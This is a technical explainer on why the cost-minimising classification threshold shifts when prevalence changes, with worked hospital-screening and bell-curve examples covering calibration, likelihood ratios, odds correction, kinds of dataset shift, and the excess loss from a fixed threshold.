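# Fixed decision thresholds under changing prevalence: why the best threshold moves and what it costs to leave it where it was

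## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A decision threshold is the cut-off that turns a model's score into an action. Suppose a hospital's screening model estimates each patient's chance of having a certain disease, and staff call back everyone who scores 0.25 or above. The hospital chose that cut-off in a year when 10% of its screened patients had the disease. Some years later, 2% have it. The model and the cut-off are unchanged, and the disease looks the same in the people who have it.

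*Helicobacter pylori*, the main infectious cause of stomach cancer, for example, has become much rarer worldwide in recent decades. Kakiuchi, Okuda and colleagues (2026) reviewed Japan's school screening programmes in *Adolescent Helicobacter pylori Screening for Gastric Cancer Prevention* and concluded that health services should keep revisiting whom they screen and how as infection declines.

### The terms

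A case is *positive* if it truly has the condition, such as a disease or fraud, and *negative* if it does not. A *score* is the number a model gives a case, and a higher score means the case is more likely to be positive. The *threshold* is the score at or above which the system flags a case. *Prevalence*, or the base rate, is the share of cases that are positive, written π.

Every decision has one of four outcomes. Flagging a positive case gives a true positive, and not flagging it gives a false negative, or miss. Flagging a negative case gives a false positive, or false alarm, and not flagging it gives a true negative. The *false-negative rate* (FNR) is the share of positives that the system misses. The true-positive rate (TPR), called sensitivity in medicine and recall in computer science, is 1 minus the FNR. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of negatives that the system flags,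 and specificity is 1 minus the FPR. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

*Precision*, called positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. Unlike the two error rates, which are each calculated within a single class, precision is calculated from flagged cases in both classes, so it depends on how many cases each class has.

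Suppose the hospital's model, at its threshold, catches 80% of positives and flags 5% of negatives. Habibzadeh (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, works through a hypothetical test with these rates at prevalences of 30% and 20%. The same arithmetic applies to the hospital's two years.

| Prevalence | Positives among 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Correctly left alone | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
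| 30% | 300 | 240 | 60 | 35 | 665 | 87% |
| 20% | 200 | 160 | 40 | 40 | 760 | 80% |
| 10% | 100 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 | 64% |
| 2% | 20 | 16 | 4 | 49 | 931 | 25% |

The error rates are identical in every row. (Habibzadeh's "false-negative rate" does change with prevalence, because it divides misses by everyone tested.) As prevalence falls from 10% to 2%, the number of false alarms barely changes, but true positives fall from 80 to 16. Nearly two in three callbacks find disease at 10% prevalence, compared with one in four at 2%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, rises from 93.5% to 94.7% because there are fewer people with the disease to miss. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) warn in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that comparing accuracy across samples with different prevalences is generally not meaningful.

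In symbols:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

The same relation is easier to handle in odds. A flag is 16 times as common among positives as among negatives (80% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds of disease by 16. At 10% prevalence the odds start at 1 to 9 and end at 16 to 9. At 2% they start at 1 to 49 and end at 16 to 49. The factor of 16 is the flag's *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as common a result is among positives as among negatives. Each individual score also has a likelihood ratio, and the best threshold depends on the ratio for individual scores rather than the one for the flag.

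### How far precision falls, and whether the error rates hold still

Published examples show larger drops in precision than the hospital's. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, cite a calculation by Germany's public health institute for rapid coronavirus tests with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Precision is 81.6% when 10% of people have the infection and 2.0% when 0.05% have it. *Routine Laboratory-Based Machine Learning for Discriminating Multiple Myeloma from Clinical Mimickers* reports 93% precision for a blood-cancer model in the study's own patients, 48.1% of whom had myeloma. At the same threshold, it projects a precision of 62% at a prevalence of 10% and 13% at 1%.

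Few people get this right unaided. Hefter and colleagues gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students, and 65% to 93% of the answers were wrong, depending on the problem. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with decades of earlier work on physicians.

At low prevalence, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate, because nearly everyone tested is negative. The heart-rhythm detector in *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network* found only 58.3% of atrial fibrillation cases in one cohort, with a specificity of 99.3%. At a reference prevalence of 2%, those rates give a precision of 0.63. In a second cohort, the detector had far higher sensitivity but lower specificity, and its precision at the same prevalence was 0.53.

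All of these projections assume that both error rates stay fixed as prevalence changes, but often they don't. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain the usual reason in medicine. Many diseases lie on a continuum, and tests err most on people close to the diagnostic line. If a disease becomes rarer because the whole population has become healthier, a larger share of the remaining patients are borderline, so sensitivity falls and specificity rises. Their worked example is a test for bacterial infection, used where 10% of patients are infected. A patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of infection if sensitivity and specificity match those from a study of clear-cut hospital cases and unrelated controls (both 97%), but only a 50% chance if they match those from a general-population study (72% and 92%).

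*Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) evaluates a detector of bad practice in the scripts that build and test software. The detector's precision was 88% on a benchmark with equal numbers of positives and negatives, and would be about 46% at 10% prevalence if its error rates stayed the same. On historical scripts with 31.5% prevalence, the false-positive rate rose from 9.47% to 14.86%, and precision was 71.7% instead of the 77.9% expected from the benchmark error rates. The change in prevalence still accounts for most of the drop from 88%.

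### Costs and calibration

Counting errors treats a missed tumour and a needless follow-up test as equals. *Misclassification loss* is the cost of missed positives plus the cost of false alarms, with a stated cost for each. For placing a threshold only the *cost ratio* matters, the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm. Write it as r and let a false alarm cost 1. The average loss per case is then

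$$L = r\,\pi\,\text{FNR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}.$$

No dataset contains r. Habibzadeh suggests taking it from expert consensus, decision analysis, health economics or clinical guidelines, and reasonable institutions will differ.

Suppose the hospital sets r at 3, counting a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm. Its cut-off of 0.25 then makes sense. For a patient with a 25% chance of disease, the expected loss is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 without a callback and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 with one. Above 25%, calling the patient back has the lower expected loss.

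This only works if a score of 0.25 means a 25% probability. A model is *calibrated* when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the cases it puts at 20% turn out positive. A model can produce scores between 0 and 1 without being calibrated, and a calibrated model is not necessarily useful. Flores and colleagues give the example of a forecast that assigns everybody the average risk, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help with decisions about individuals.

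Calibration also depends on both the model and the population. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, note that a classifier cannot in general be calibrated for two samples with different prevalences. Suppose 100 of the hospital's patients score exactly 0.25 in the year of 10% prevalence. Of these, 25 are ill and 75 are healthy. When prevalence falls to 2%, ill patients become one fifth as common at every score and healthy patients become slightly more common, so there are now 5 ill patients and about 82 healthy ones at that score. Their chance of disease is 5 in 87, or roughly 6%, but staff still call them back under a rule meant for 25% risk.

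### ROC curves and AUC

Many evaluations use a range of thresholds instead of one. Lowering the threshold from the highest score to the lowest and plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at each step gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, or *ROC curve*. The hospital's threshold corresponds to the point where the false-positive rate is 0.05 and the true-positive rate is 0.80. The area under the curve, or *AUC*, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every positive scores higher than every negative.

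The ROC curve and the area under it (AUC) do not change with prevalence, because neither formula contains π. If the hospital had 4,000 more healthy patients like those it already has, false alarms would grow in the same proportion as negatives, so their ratio would stay at 5%. AUC is based on comparing one positive with one negative at a time, so the number of each does not affect it. If the scores in the two classes follow bell curves of the same width, the hospital's error rates imply an AUC of about 0.96 in all four rows of the table.

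AUC does not depend on prevalence, which is convenient for comparing how well two models rank cases but a serious gap when monitoring a threshold. A dashboard that tracks only AUC would show a flat line while precision fell from 64% to 25%. AUC is also unaffected by poor calibration. Flores and colleagues describe it as measuring the ideally calibrated version of a score, however well calibrated the actual score is. If every score from the hospital's model were halved, AUC would not change, although far fewer patients would reach the 0.25 threshold.

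### Four ways the data can change

At the hospital only the prevalence changed. This is *label shift*, also called prior probability shift, in which the share of positives changes while the distribution of features within each class stays the same. In flu season more of the coughing people in a waiting room have flu, but flu still produces the same cough. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, considers the assumption of label shift most apt where the class causes the features, as a disease causes its symptoms. Model builders can also create label shift by discarding some of the majority class to make training easier.

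Under *covariate shift*, the mix of cases changes but the chance of being positive, given the features, stays the same. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives the example of shoppers whose habits change with the seasons while fraudsters keep using the same methods. Covariate shift can also change prevalence. If a clinic starts to see older patients, more of its patients are ill, even though the risk for any given 70-year-old has not changed. A model that gave the right probability for each kind of patient still does, so the cut-off of 0.25 can stay. A fall in prevalence from 10% to 2% is therefore not enough reason by itself to move a threshold.

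*Score shift* is a change in the location or spread of the scores in one or both classes. For example, when a camera's sensor is damaged or the lighting changes, the measurements and scores change even though the objects and their proportions are the same. González and colleagues classify the damaged sensor as covariate shift. Score shift deserves its own name in a discussion of thresholds because, if all the scores rise, a fixed threshold gives different error rates even when prevalence stays the same.

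Finally, the relation between features and label can itself change, which is called *concept shift*. Certain hazy patches on a chest X-ray might once have been labelled bacterial pneumonia, but after 2020 the same patches might mean COVID-19 (*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, 2024). *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites evidence that concept shift is the largest source of lost performance across a wide range of real datasets. If that holds for systems with fixed thresholds, moving the threshold will often recover only part of the lost performance.

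These categories are less distinct than their names suggest. Label shift also changes the chance of disease given a symptom, as the patients scoring 0.25 showed. It differs from the others in that the pattern of symptoms stays the same within each group, ill and healthy.

Some methods divide a drop in a model's performance by cause. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, examine a model that predicts employment. It was trained on data from West Virginia, and its accuracy falls from 70% there to 61% in Maryland. Their method attributes part of such a drop to a different mix of people and part to a different relation between demographics and employment. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from a similar two-part split. Neither method has a separate term for the threshold, so the harm from a badly placed threshold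 is counted in the other terms.

The hospital example shows why that term matters. With r at 3, the loss per 1,000 patients was 105 at 10% prevalence (20 misses at 3 each, plus 45 false alarms) and is 61 at 2%. The total has fallen, but some of the remaining loss may be avoidable. A higher threshold that catches 55% of the ill and flags 1% of the healthy would have had a loss of 144 in the first year, compared with 105 for the existing cut-off. At 2% prevalence, its loss is about 37, compared with 61. The difference of about 24, for the same model and the same patients, is the *excess loss* of the old cut-off.

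The calculation is easy in this example because the model's ability to rank patients never changed. In a working system the ranking may have deteriorated too, and we can't tell from the total loss alone how much comes from the threshold, how much from a weaker model, and how much from the changed mix of cases.

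## How the best threshold depends on prevalence

After the hospital's prevalence fell from 10% to 2%, a stricter cut-off would have reduced the loss by about 24 per 1,000 patients, but it was only one of many the hospital could have tried. We can find the best one by treating the loss as a function of the threshold and looking for the point where the loss stops falling.

### The likelihood-ratio condition

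With separate symbols for the cost of a miss, $c_{FN}$, and of a false alarm, $c_{FP}$ (so that $r = c_{FN}/c_{FP}$), the expected loss per case at a threshold t is

$$L(t) = c_{FN}\,\pi\,\text{FNR}(t) + c_{FP}\,(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}(t).$$

Write $f_1(t)$ for the density of scores among positives and $f_0(t)$ for the density among negatives. (A density is the height of a histogram whose total area is 1.) If the hospital raises its threshold slightly, from t to t + dt, it stops flagging the patients who score in that narrow strip. The false-negative rate rises by $f_1(t)\,dt$ and the false-positive rate falls by $f_0(t)\,dt$, so

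$$\frac{dL}{dt} = c_{FN}\,\pi\,f_1(t) - c_{FP}\,(1-\pi)\,f_0(t).$$

While the second term is bigger than the first, raising the threshold saves more on false alarms than it adds in misses. At the best threshold the two terms are equal, which means

$$\frac{f_1(t)}{f_0(t)} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,c_{FP}}{\pi\,c_{FN}} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi\,r}.$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio of the score t. The right side, the *required likelihood ratio*, is the odds against a random case being positive, divided by the cost ratio.

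When prevalence falls, the ratio of negatives to positives rises, and so does the required likelihood ratio. Higher scores normally have higher likelihood ratios, so the best threshold rises too. For example, at 10% prevalence, calling back the hospital's 100 patients who scored exactly 0.25 caught 25 ill patients and produced 75 false alarms. At r = 3, catching those 25 avoided a loss of 75, which equaled the loss from the false alarms. At 2% prevalence, calling back the patients with that score avoids a loss of only 15 and produces 82 false alarms. Those patients now belong below the threshold, along with many who score higher.

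On a ROC curve, a score's likelihood ratio is the slope at the corresponding point. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, draw lines of equal expected cost across the ROC plot. Each line's slope is the required likelihood ratio, and the best threshold is where the highest such line touches the curve. With five negatives to every positive and equal costs, the slope is 5, and the line touches the steep part of the curve, where the system flags few cases. If a miss instead costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the slope falls to 1/5, and the line touches the flat part, where the system flags many. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* applies this slope rule to cut-offs for liver stiffness, with harm and benefit in place of the two costs.

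This condition uses the ratio for people exactly at the cut-off, not the hospital's 16 for everyone flagged. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019), in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, describe a long-standing confusion between the two in the scientific literature. In their example, a blood-sugar reading of exactly 98 mg/dL is 2.68 times as common in people with diabetes as in healthy people, while a reading of 98 or more is 12 times as common. At a prevalence of 10%, 98 is therefore the best cut-off for somebody who considers a miss 3.4 times as bad as a false alarm (9 ÷ 2.68). Using 12 by mistake gives 0.75, which would wrongly make 98 the best cut-off for somebody who considers a false alarm worse than a miss.

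The condition picks out the best threshold only if the likelihood ratio keeps rising with the score. In the blood-sugar example it doesn't at low readings, because readings vary more among people with diabetes. The ratio is lowest near 80 mg/dL, at about 0.11, and is higher again at 70, at 0.33. Two thresholds therefore give a required ratio of 0.2, and the loss peaks at the lower one. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* sets out the safe version of the rule, which is to flag every case whose likelihood ratio exceeds the required value.

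There may also be no solution. Suppose the hospital had kept only its yes-or-no flags, not the scores. At 2% prevalence and r = 3, the required likelihood ratio is 49/3, or 16.3, and a flag's ratio is only 16, so the callbacks are no longer worth making. Their loss was 61 per 1,000 patients, compared with 60 if the hospital had called nobody back.

*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reports a real case close to this limit, using a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a video model's internal activity whether the model has seen enough evidence. On seven test sets where 13% to 29% of cases were positive, a threshold carried over from balanced data was on average 23 percentage points less accurate than the *oracle threshold*, the best threshold found afterwards with the true labels. On five balanced sets the gap was under 1 point. Moving the threshold removed most of the damage, but even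 the oracle threshold beat a constant answer of "not ready" by at most 2.8 points on the seven unbalanced sets, so the probe added little there, at least if accuracy is the measure and both kinds of error are equally serious.

### A worked example with two bell curves

Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 among negatives and 2 among positives. This model is fairly good, with an AUC of about 0.92. Suppose also that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

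Dividing one density by the other gives a likelihood ratio of $e^{2s-2}$ for a score s. Setting it equal to the required ratio and solving for s gives the best threshold:

$$s^* = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{10\,\pi}.$$

| Prevalence | Required likelihood ratio | Best score threshold | Positives caught | Negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.23 | 0.27 | 96% | 39% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 85% | 17% |
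| 5% | 1.90 | 1.32 | 75% | 9% |
| 2% | 4.90 | 1.79 | 58% | 4% |

At 2% prevalence, the best threshold misses 42% of positives, even though each miss adds as much to the loss as ten false alarms. A screening service that has promised to catch 85% of cases can't keep that promise and also minimize its loss.

The best threshold depends on the logarithm of the odds, so how far it moves depends on the proportional change in prevalence. A fall from 2% to 1% raises it by 0.35, while a fall from 30% to 29% raises it by only 0.02.

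How far the best threshold moves also depends on how well the model separates the classes. If the two means were 1 apart instead of 2, a fall in prevalence from 10% to 2% would move the best threshold by 1.69 instead of 0.85. With a weaker model, each extra point of score is weaker evidence, so the threshold has to move further to reach the same likelihood ratio. Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, give the error rates for any separation. The losses from leaving the threshold at 0.95 have to be calculated separately.

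### Thresholds on probabilities

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a single case instead of a population. If a case has probability p of being positive, flagging it has an expected loss of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, and leaving it alone has an expected loss of $p\,c_{FN}$. Flagging is at least as good when

$$p \ge \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}} = \frac{1}{1+r}.$$

This gives the hospital's cut-off of 0.25 at r = 3, and 1/11, or 9.1%, in the worked example. The formula contains no prevalence.

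Elkan's full version also allows correct decisions to have costs or benefits. In that case $c_{FP}$ is how much worse a false alarm is than leaving the same case alone, and $c_{FN}$ is how much worse a miss is than a catch. The German credit dataset, a collection of loan applicants, comes with a table of costs: 5 for lending to somebody who defaults, 1 for refusing somebody who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. Elkan objects that refusing a loan leaves the bank in the same position whatever the applicant would have done, so every refusal should have the same cost and the profit on a good loan should appear as a gain. Correcting the table changes the bank's total, but the threshold stays at a 1/6 chance of default because the differences between lending and refusing are still 5 and 1.

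Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's credit-card example, refusing a fraudulent purchase gains $20 and refusing a legitimate one loses $20. Approving a fraudulent purchase loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should then refuse a $100 purchase if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 purchase if it is above about 4%, so no single probability threshold is best for both.

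### Why the two results agree

One formula for the best threshold includes prevalence and the other does not, yet they lead to the same decisions. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is positive are its likelihood ratio times the odds before anyone saw the score:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

Substituting the required likelihood ratio into this equation cancels π and leaves odds of 1/r, which is a probability of 1/(1 + r). The probability threshold does not depend on prevalence because a correct probability already accounts for it.

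A model calibrated at an old prevalence $\pi_0$ includes the old one. Label shift leaves every likelihood ratio as it was and changes only the starting odds, so all the model's probabilities become wrong in the same proportion, measured in odds. To correct them for a new prevalence $\pi_1$, divide out the old odds and multiply by the new:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}.$$

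Elkan proves the same result in the form

$$p' = \pi_1\,\frac{p-p\,\pi_0}{\pi_0-p\,\pi_0+\pi_1 p-\pi_0\pi_1}.$$

For the hospital's patients who scored 0.25, the odds of 1 to 3 shrink by a factor of 5.4, which gives a corrected probability of 5.8%, in line with the earlier count of 5 ill patients in 87. The hospital can either correct every probability and keep its cut-off at 0.25, or leave the model alone and raise the cut-off on the old scores to 0.64, and both options flag the same patients.

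In the worked example, with a model calibrated at 10% prevalence, the equivalent thresholds are:

| Prevalence now | On raw scores | On the old model's probabilities | On corrected probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.27 | 2.5% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 0.95 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 1.32 | 17.4% | 9.1% |
| 2% | 1.79 | 35.3% | 9.1% |

So whether a threshold should stay fixed depends on what it applies to. A threshold of 9.1% on up-to-date probabilities is best at every prevalence. A threshold of 0.95 on raw scores is best only at 10% prevalence, and so is a threshold of 9.1% on the probabilities of a model that was calibrated at that prevalence and never recalibrated.

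Even a perfect model needs the correction. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, simulate two overlapping classes that are equally common at first, and then make one of them 80% of the data. The exact formula for the original population gives some of the new points a 40% to 60% chance of belonging to the larger class. The odds correction puts their true chance between 73% and 86%, and in the simulation the larger class clearly outnumbers the other among these points.

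### What the correction needs

The correction is simplest when model builders caused the shift by discarding negatives, because they know how many they removed. If they keep one negative in nine, the odds of every prediction are nine times too high, and dividing by nine corrects them. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) gives the formula and notes that it does not account for errors in the original model.

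Elkan also uses the relation in reverse. Many learning methods effectively apply a threshold of 0.5, and changing the number of negatives in the training data can make 0.5 correspond to any other chosen threshold. For the 9.1% threshold in the worked example, the number of negatives is multiplied by one tenth. But Elkan argues that this rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce. He recommends training on the unaltered data and then applying the cost-based threshold to the predicted probabilities.

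The correction fails if the cases within a class have changed. *SMOTE*, a popular method for balancing data, creates artificial positives by interpolating between real ones, so the training positives no longer look like real positives. When *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) applied the prevalence correction after SMOTE, the calibration error rose from 0.090 to 0.096. AUC stayed at 0.863 because the correction never changes the order of the cases.

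The correction also carries over any errors in the old calibration and sometimes enlarges them. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove an upper limit on this growth, which is 7.7 times the old error when prevalence rises from 10% to 30%. Much smaller growth can change a decision. Suppose the old model gives a patient a 2% chance of disease when the right figure is 3%. After prevalence rises to 30%, the corrected probability is 7.3% when it should be 10.7%, so the patient falls below the 9.1% cut-off instead of above it.

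Flores and colleagues point out that a model used with a single threshold needs to be well calibrated only around that threshold, but that uncertain prevalence widens the range where calibration matters. In the worked example, if prevalence can be anywhere between 2% and 30%, the old model's probabilities must be accurate from 2.5% to 35.3%. An evaluation that checks calibration only near 9.1% would miss most of that range.

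*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) identifies two further limits. A model's average prediction can match the old prevalence even when its individual probabilities are wrong for that prevalence. Rescaling also can't change a predicted probability of zero, because zero odds stay zero whatever the multiplier. Estimating the new prevalence is a separate difficulty, since it usually has to be done without labels.

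### When prevalence changes and the threshold should not

Under covariate shift, the probabilities stay right and the correction does harm. Suppose a clinic has younger patients, 5% of whom are ill, and older patients, 30% of whom are ill. At first 80% of its patients are younger, so prevalence is 10%. Later 80% are older, so prevalence is 25%. The model uses each patient's age to give the right probability, 5% or 30%. With a cost ratio of 10 and a cut-off of 9.1%, staff call back only the older patients, which is the best policy both before and after the change.

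The likelihood-ratio condition gives the same answer, because under covariate shift the likelihood ratios change too. Being older is at first 3.9 times as common among the ill as among the healthy, and later 1.3 times as common. The required ratio also falls by two-thirds, from 0.9 to 0.3, so the likelihood ratio for older patients stays above it and the ratio for younger patients stays below.

If the clinic saw prevalence rise and applied the odds correction, it would triple every patient's odds. The younger patients' estimated risk would rise from 5% to 14%, and they would get callbacks. Each callback has an expected loss of 0.95, compared with 0.50 for leaving the patient alone. The clinic therefore has to know why prevalence changed before it applies the correction.

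Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, suggests considering whether the outcome causes the features or the features cause the outcome. Diagnosis usually fits label shift because diseases cause symptoms, so the ROC curve stays the same but the model loses calibration. In prognosis, the features usually come first, as age and diabetes come before a heart attack. If hospitals differ only in their mix of patients, a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated but its ROC curve changes.

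The evidence covers only the half of this prediction that concerns discrimination. Van Amsterdam compared the original AUCs of 342 heart-disease models with their AUCs in later validation studies and found that the relative change varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). Only 16 of the 1,170 validation studies concerned diagnostic models, and the data included no measures of calibration, which matters more for a probability threshold. Many diagnostic models also mix symptoms with risk factors such as age, so a real model may fit neither description.

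Whether the covariate shift assumption holds also depends on which features the model uses. If the clinic's model had no access to age and gave everybody 10%, the move to older patients would have left every prediction too low, since the right figure for a random patient is now 25%. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) shows that the assumption can hold for a full set of features and fail for a simplified version of them. Even with the right features, a model that hasn't learned the true relation between features and outcome can lose its calibration when the mix of patients changes, as *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) illustrates.

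Real changes often combine several kinds of shift. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, split five datasets by characteristics such as patient age, census region and clinical cohort, and warn that such splits generally produce more than one kind of shift. The best threshold on the old probabilities may then lie anywhere between the old threshold and the fully corrected one, or outside that range if the relation between features and outcome has also changed.

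### When costs change with prevalence

The required likelihood ratio depends on the odds of being positive multiplied by the cost ratio, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. In the worked example, if prevalence fell from 10% to 2% while the cost ratio rose from 10 to 54, the best score threshold would stay at 0.95, but the best threshold on corrected probabilities would fall from 9.1% to 1.8%. Provost and Fawcett note that in fraud detection the amount of fraud changes monthly, and that costs change with staffing and reimbursement.

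Many medical researchers implicitly assume this cancellation when they choose the threshold that maximizes *Youden's index*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and has no explicit term for costs. The likelihood ratio at that threshold is 1, whatever the prevalence. In the worked example, the threshold is always a score of 1.0, which is close to the best threshold at 10% prevalence but far too low at 2%.

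Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that choosing the threshold that maximizes J implies a cost ratio of (1 − π)/π, where π is the prevalence. A missed patient therefore counts as much as three false alarms at 25% prevalence, but only a third as much as one false alarm at 75%. Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist caring less about missing lung cancer in men than in women because the disease is more common in men.

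Smits also gives a case where the assumption is reasonable. In a low-prevalence population, a positive screening result may only send somebody to a doctor, while in a high-prevalence one it may lead to an invasive procedure, so false alarms do more harm where the disease is common. But the costs need not change in exactly the proportion that keeps the likelihood ratio at 1. A health service that states its cost ratio openly can check whether they do.

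A fixed number of staff can push the threshold in the wrong direction. Provost and Fawcett consider a workforce that can handle a set number of cases and a system that should give it the best cases up to that number. If prevalence falls, fewer cases reach any given score, so the threshold has to come down to keep everybody busy. In the worked example, the best threshold at 10% prevalence flags 24% of cases. To keep flagging 24% at 2% prevalence, the team would have to lower its threshold from 0.95 to 0.75, even though the loss is lowest at 1.79. That makes sense only if a miss is now about 81 times as bad as a false alarm, for example because checking a false alarm takes little away from other work when the investigators would otherwise be idle.

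## How loss grows when prevalence moves and the threshold does not

In the worked example with two bell curves, the best score threshold is 0.95 at 10% prevalence and 1.79 at 2%. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at 0.95 and leaves it there while prevalence changes under label shift. The table shows the loss per 1,000 cases, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 10. The last column shows the lower of the losses from flagging nobody and flagging everybody.

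| Prevalence | Threshold fixed at 0.95 | Best threshold | Excess loss | Without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 185 | 72 | 113 | 100 |
| 2% | 198 | 119 | 78 | 200 |
| 5% | 236 | 213 | 23 | 500 |
| 8% | 275 | 272 | 3 | 800 |
| 10% | 301 | 301 | 0 | 900 |
| 30% | 559 | 401 | 158 | 700 |

(The excess losses come from unrounded figures, so the row for 2% looks off by one.)

At 2% prevalence, 1,000 cases include 20 positives. The fixed threshold misses about 3 of them and raises 168 false alarms, while the best threshold misses about 8 and raises 36. Flagging nobody gives a loss of 200. The fixed threshold reduces that loss by only about 2, compared with 81 for the best threshold. The model still ranks cases as well as before, but leaving the threshold fixed removes nearly all its value. Below a prevalence of about 1.97%, the fixed threshold gives a higher loss than flagging nobody.

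As at the hospital, the total loss does not show the problem. It drops by a third, from 301 to 198, as prevalence falls from 10% to 2%, while the excess loss from leaving the threshold unchanged rises from 0 to 78.

If prevalence instead rises to 30%, the excess loss is 158, twice the excess at 2%, but it is smaller relative to the best achievable loss (39% against 66%).

### A straight line above a curve

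The pattern in the table comes from a simple piece of geometry, which holds for any score distributions and not only for bell curves.

Take the fixed threshold first. Label shift leaves the distribution of features within each class as it was, so the threshold's FNR and FPR can't change. Call the fixed threshold $t_0$. Its loss at prevalence π is

$$L(t_0,\pi) = c_{FP}\,\text{FPR}(t_0) + \pi\,\big[c_{FN}\,\text{FNR}(t_0) - c_{FP}\,\text{FPR}(t_0)\big].$$

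Everything except π is constant, so the loss is a straight line in π. In the worked example it is 172 + 1,291π per 1,000 cases, so it falls by about 13 for each percentage point that prevalence falls. The line slopes upward because 1,000 positives would produce a loss of 1,462 from misses, while 1,000 negatives would produce only 172 from false alarms. The line would be flat at the threshold that made those two losses equal. Varshney and Varshney (2013), in *Optimal Grouping for Group Minimax Hypothesis Testing*, identify this as the minimax threshold, which is one way of choosing a threshold in advance.

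The lowest achievable loss, $L^*(\pi)$, comes from choosing the best threshold at each prevalence. Its curve is concave, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never passes above it. Seven clinics of equal size that use the model show why. Five have a prevalence of 2% and two have a prevalence of 30%, so the overall prevalence is 10%. The best shared threshold is 0.95, which gives an average loss of 301 per 1,000. If each clinic chooses its own threshold, the average falls to 200. Separate thresholds can never do worse than a shared one, because every clinic could still choose the shared one.

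The general proof is the same argument in symbols. Let $\pi_m = w\pi_a + (1-w)\pi_b$ be a prevalence between two others, with w between 0 and 1, and let $t_m$ be the best threshold at $\pi_m$. Since the loss at a given threshold is a straight line in π,

$$L^*(\pi_m) = w\,L(t_m,\pi_a) + (1-w)\,L(t_m,\pi_b) \;\ge\; w\,L^*(\pi_a) + (1-w)\,L^*(\pi_b).$$

The inequality holds because $t_m$ can't give a lower loss than the best threshold at $\pi_a$ or at $\pi_b$. The curve is zero at both ends because the operator can flag nobody when there are no positives and everybody when there are no negatives.

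*The generalized underlap coefficient with an application in clustering* (Zhang, Inácio and Wade, 2026) proves that, for two classes and equal error costs, the lowest error rate at prevalence π differs from the lowest error rate at 50% by at most 2|π − ½|. The error rate at any fixed threshold is a straight line in prevalence with slope FNR − FPR, which lies between −1 and 1, so the limit can be halved to |π − ½|. Both limits apply to the lowest achievable error rate, not to the excess loss from leaving the threshold where it was.

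### Where the line touches the curve

At the prevalence the operator tuned for, the fixed threshold is the best one, so the line showing its loss meets the curve showing the best threshold's loss. Everywhere else the line is on or above the curve, because no threshold can have a lower loss than the best one. If the curve is smooth, the line must be tangent to it where they meet, because a line with a different slope would cross the curve and fall below it on one side.

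The excess loss is the vertical gap between the fixed threshold's loss, which is a straight line in prevalence, and the lowest achievable loss, which is a concave curve. The gap is therefore convex. It is zero and flat at the tuned prevalence, so a very small change in prevalence adds almost no loss. Varshney and Varshney (2008), in *Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing*, prove these properties for a decision maker who can keep track of only a few prevalences. Their example is a referee who sorts players into a few levels of dirtiness and judges each possible foul by the typical foul rate for that level instead of the player's own.

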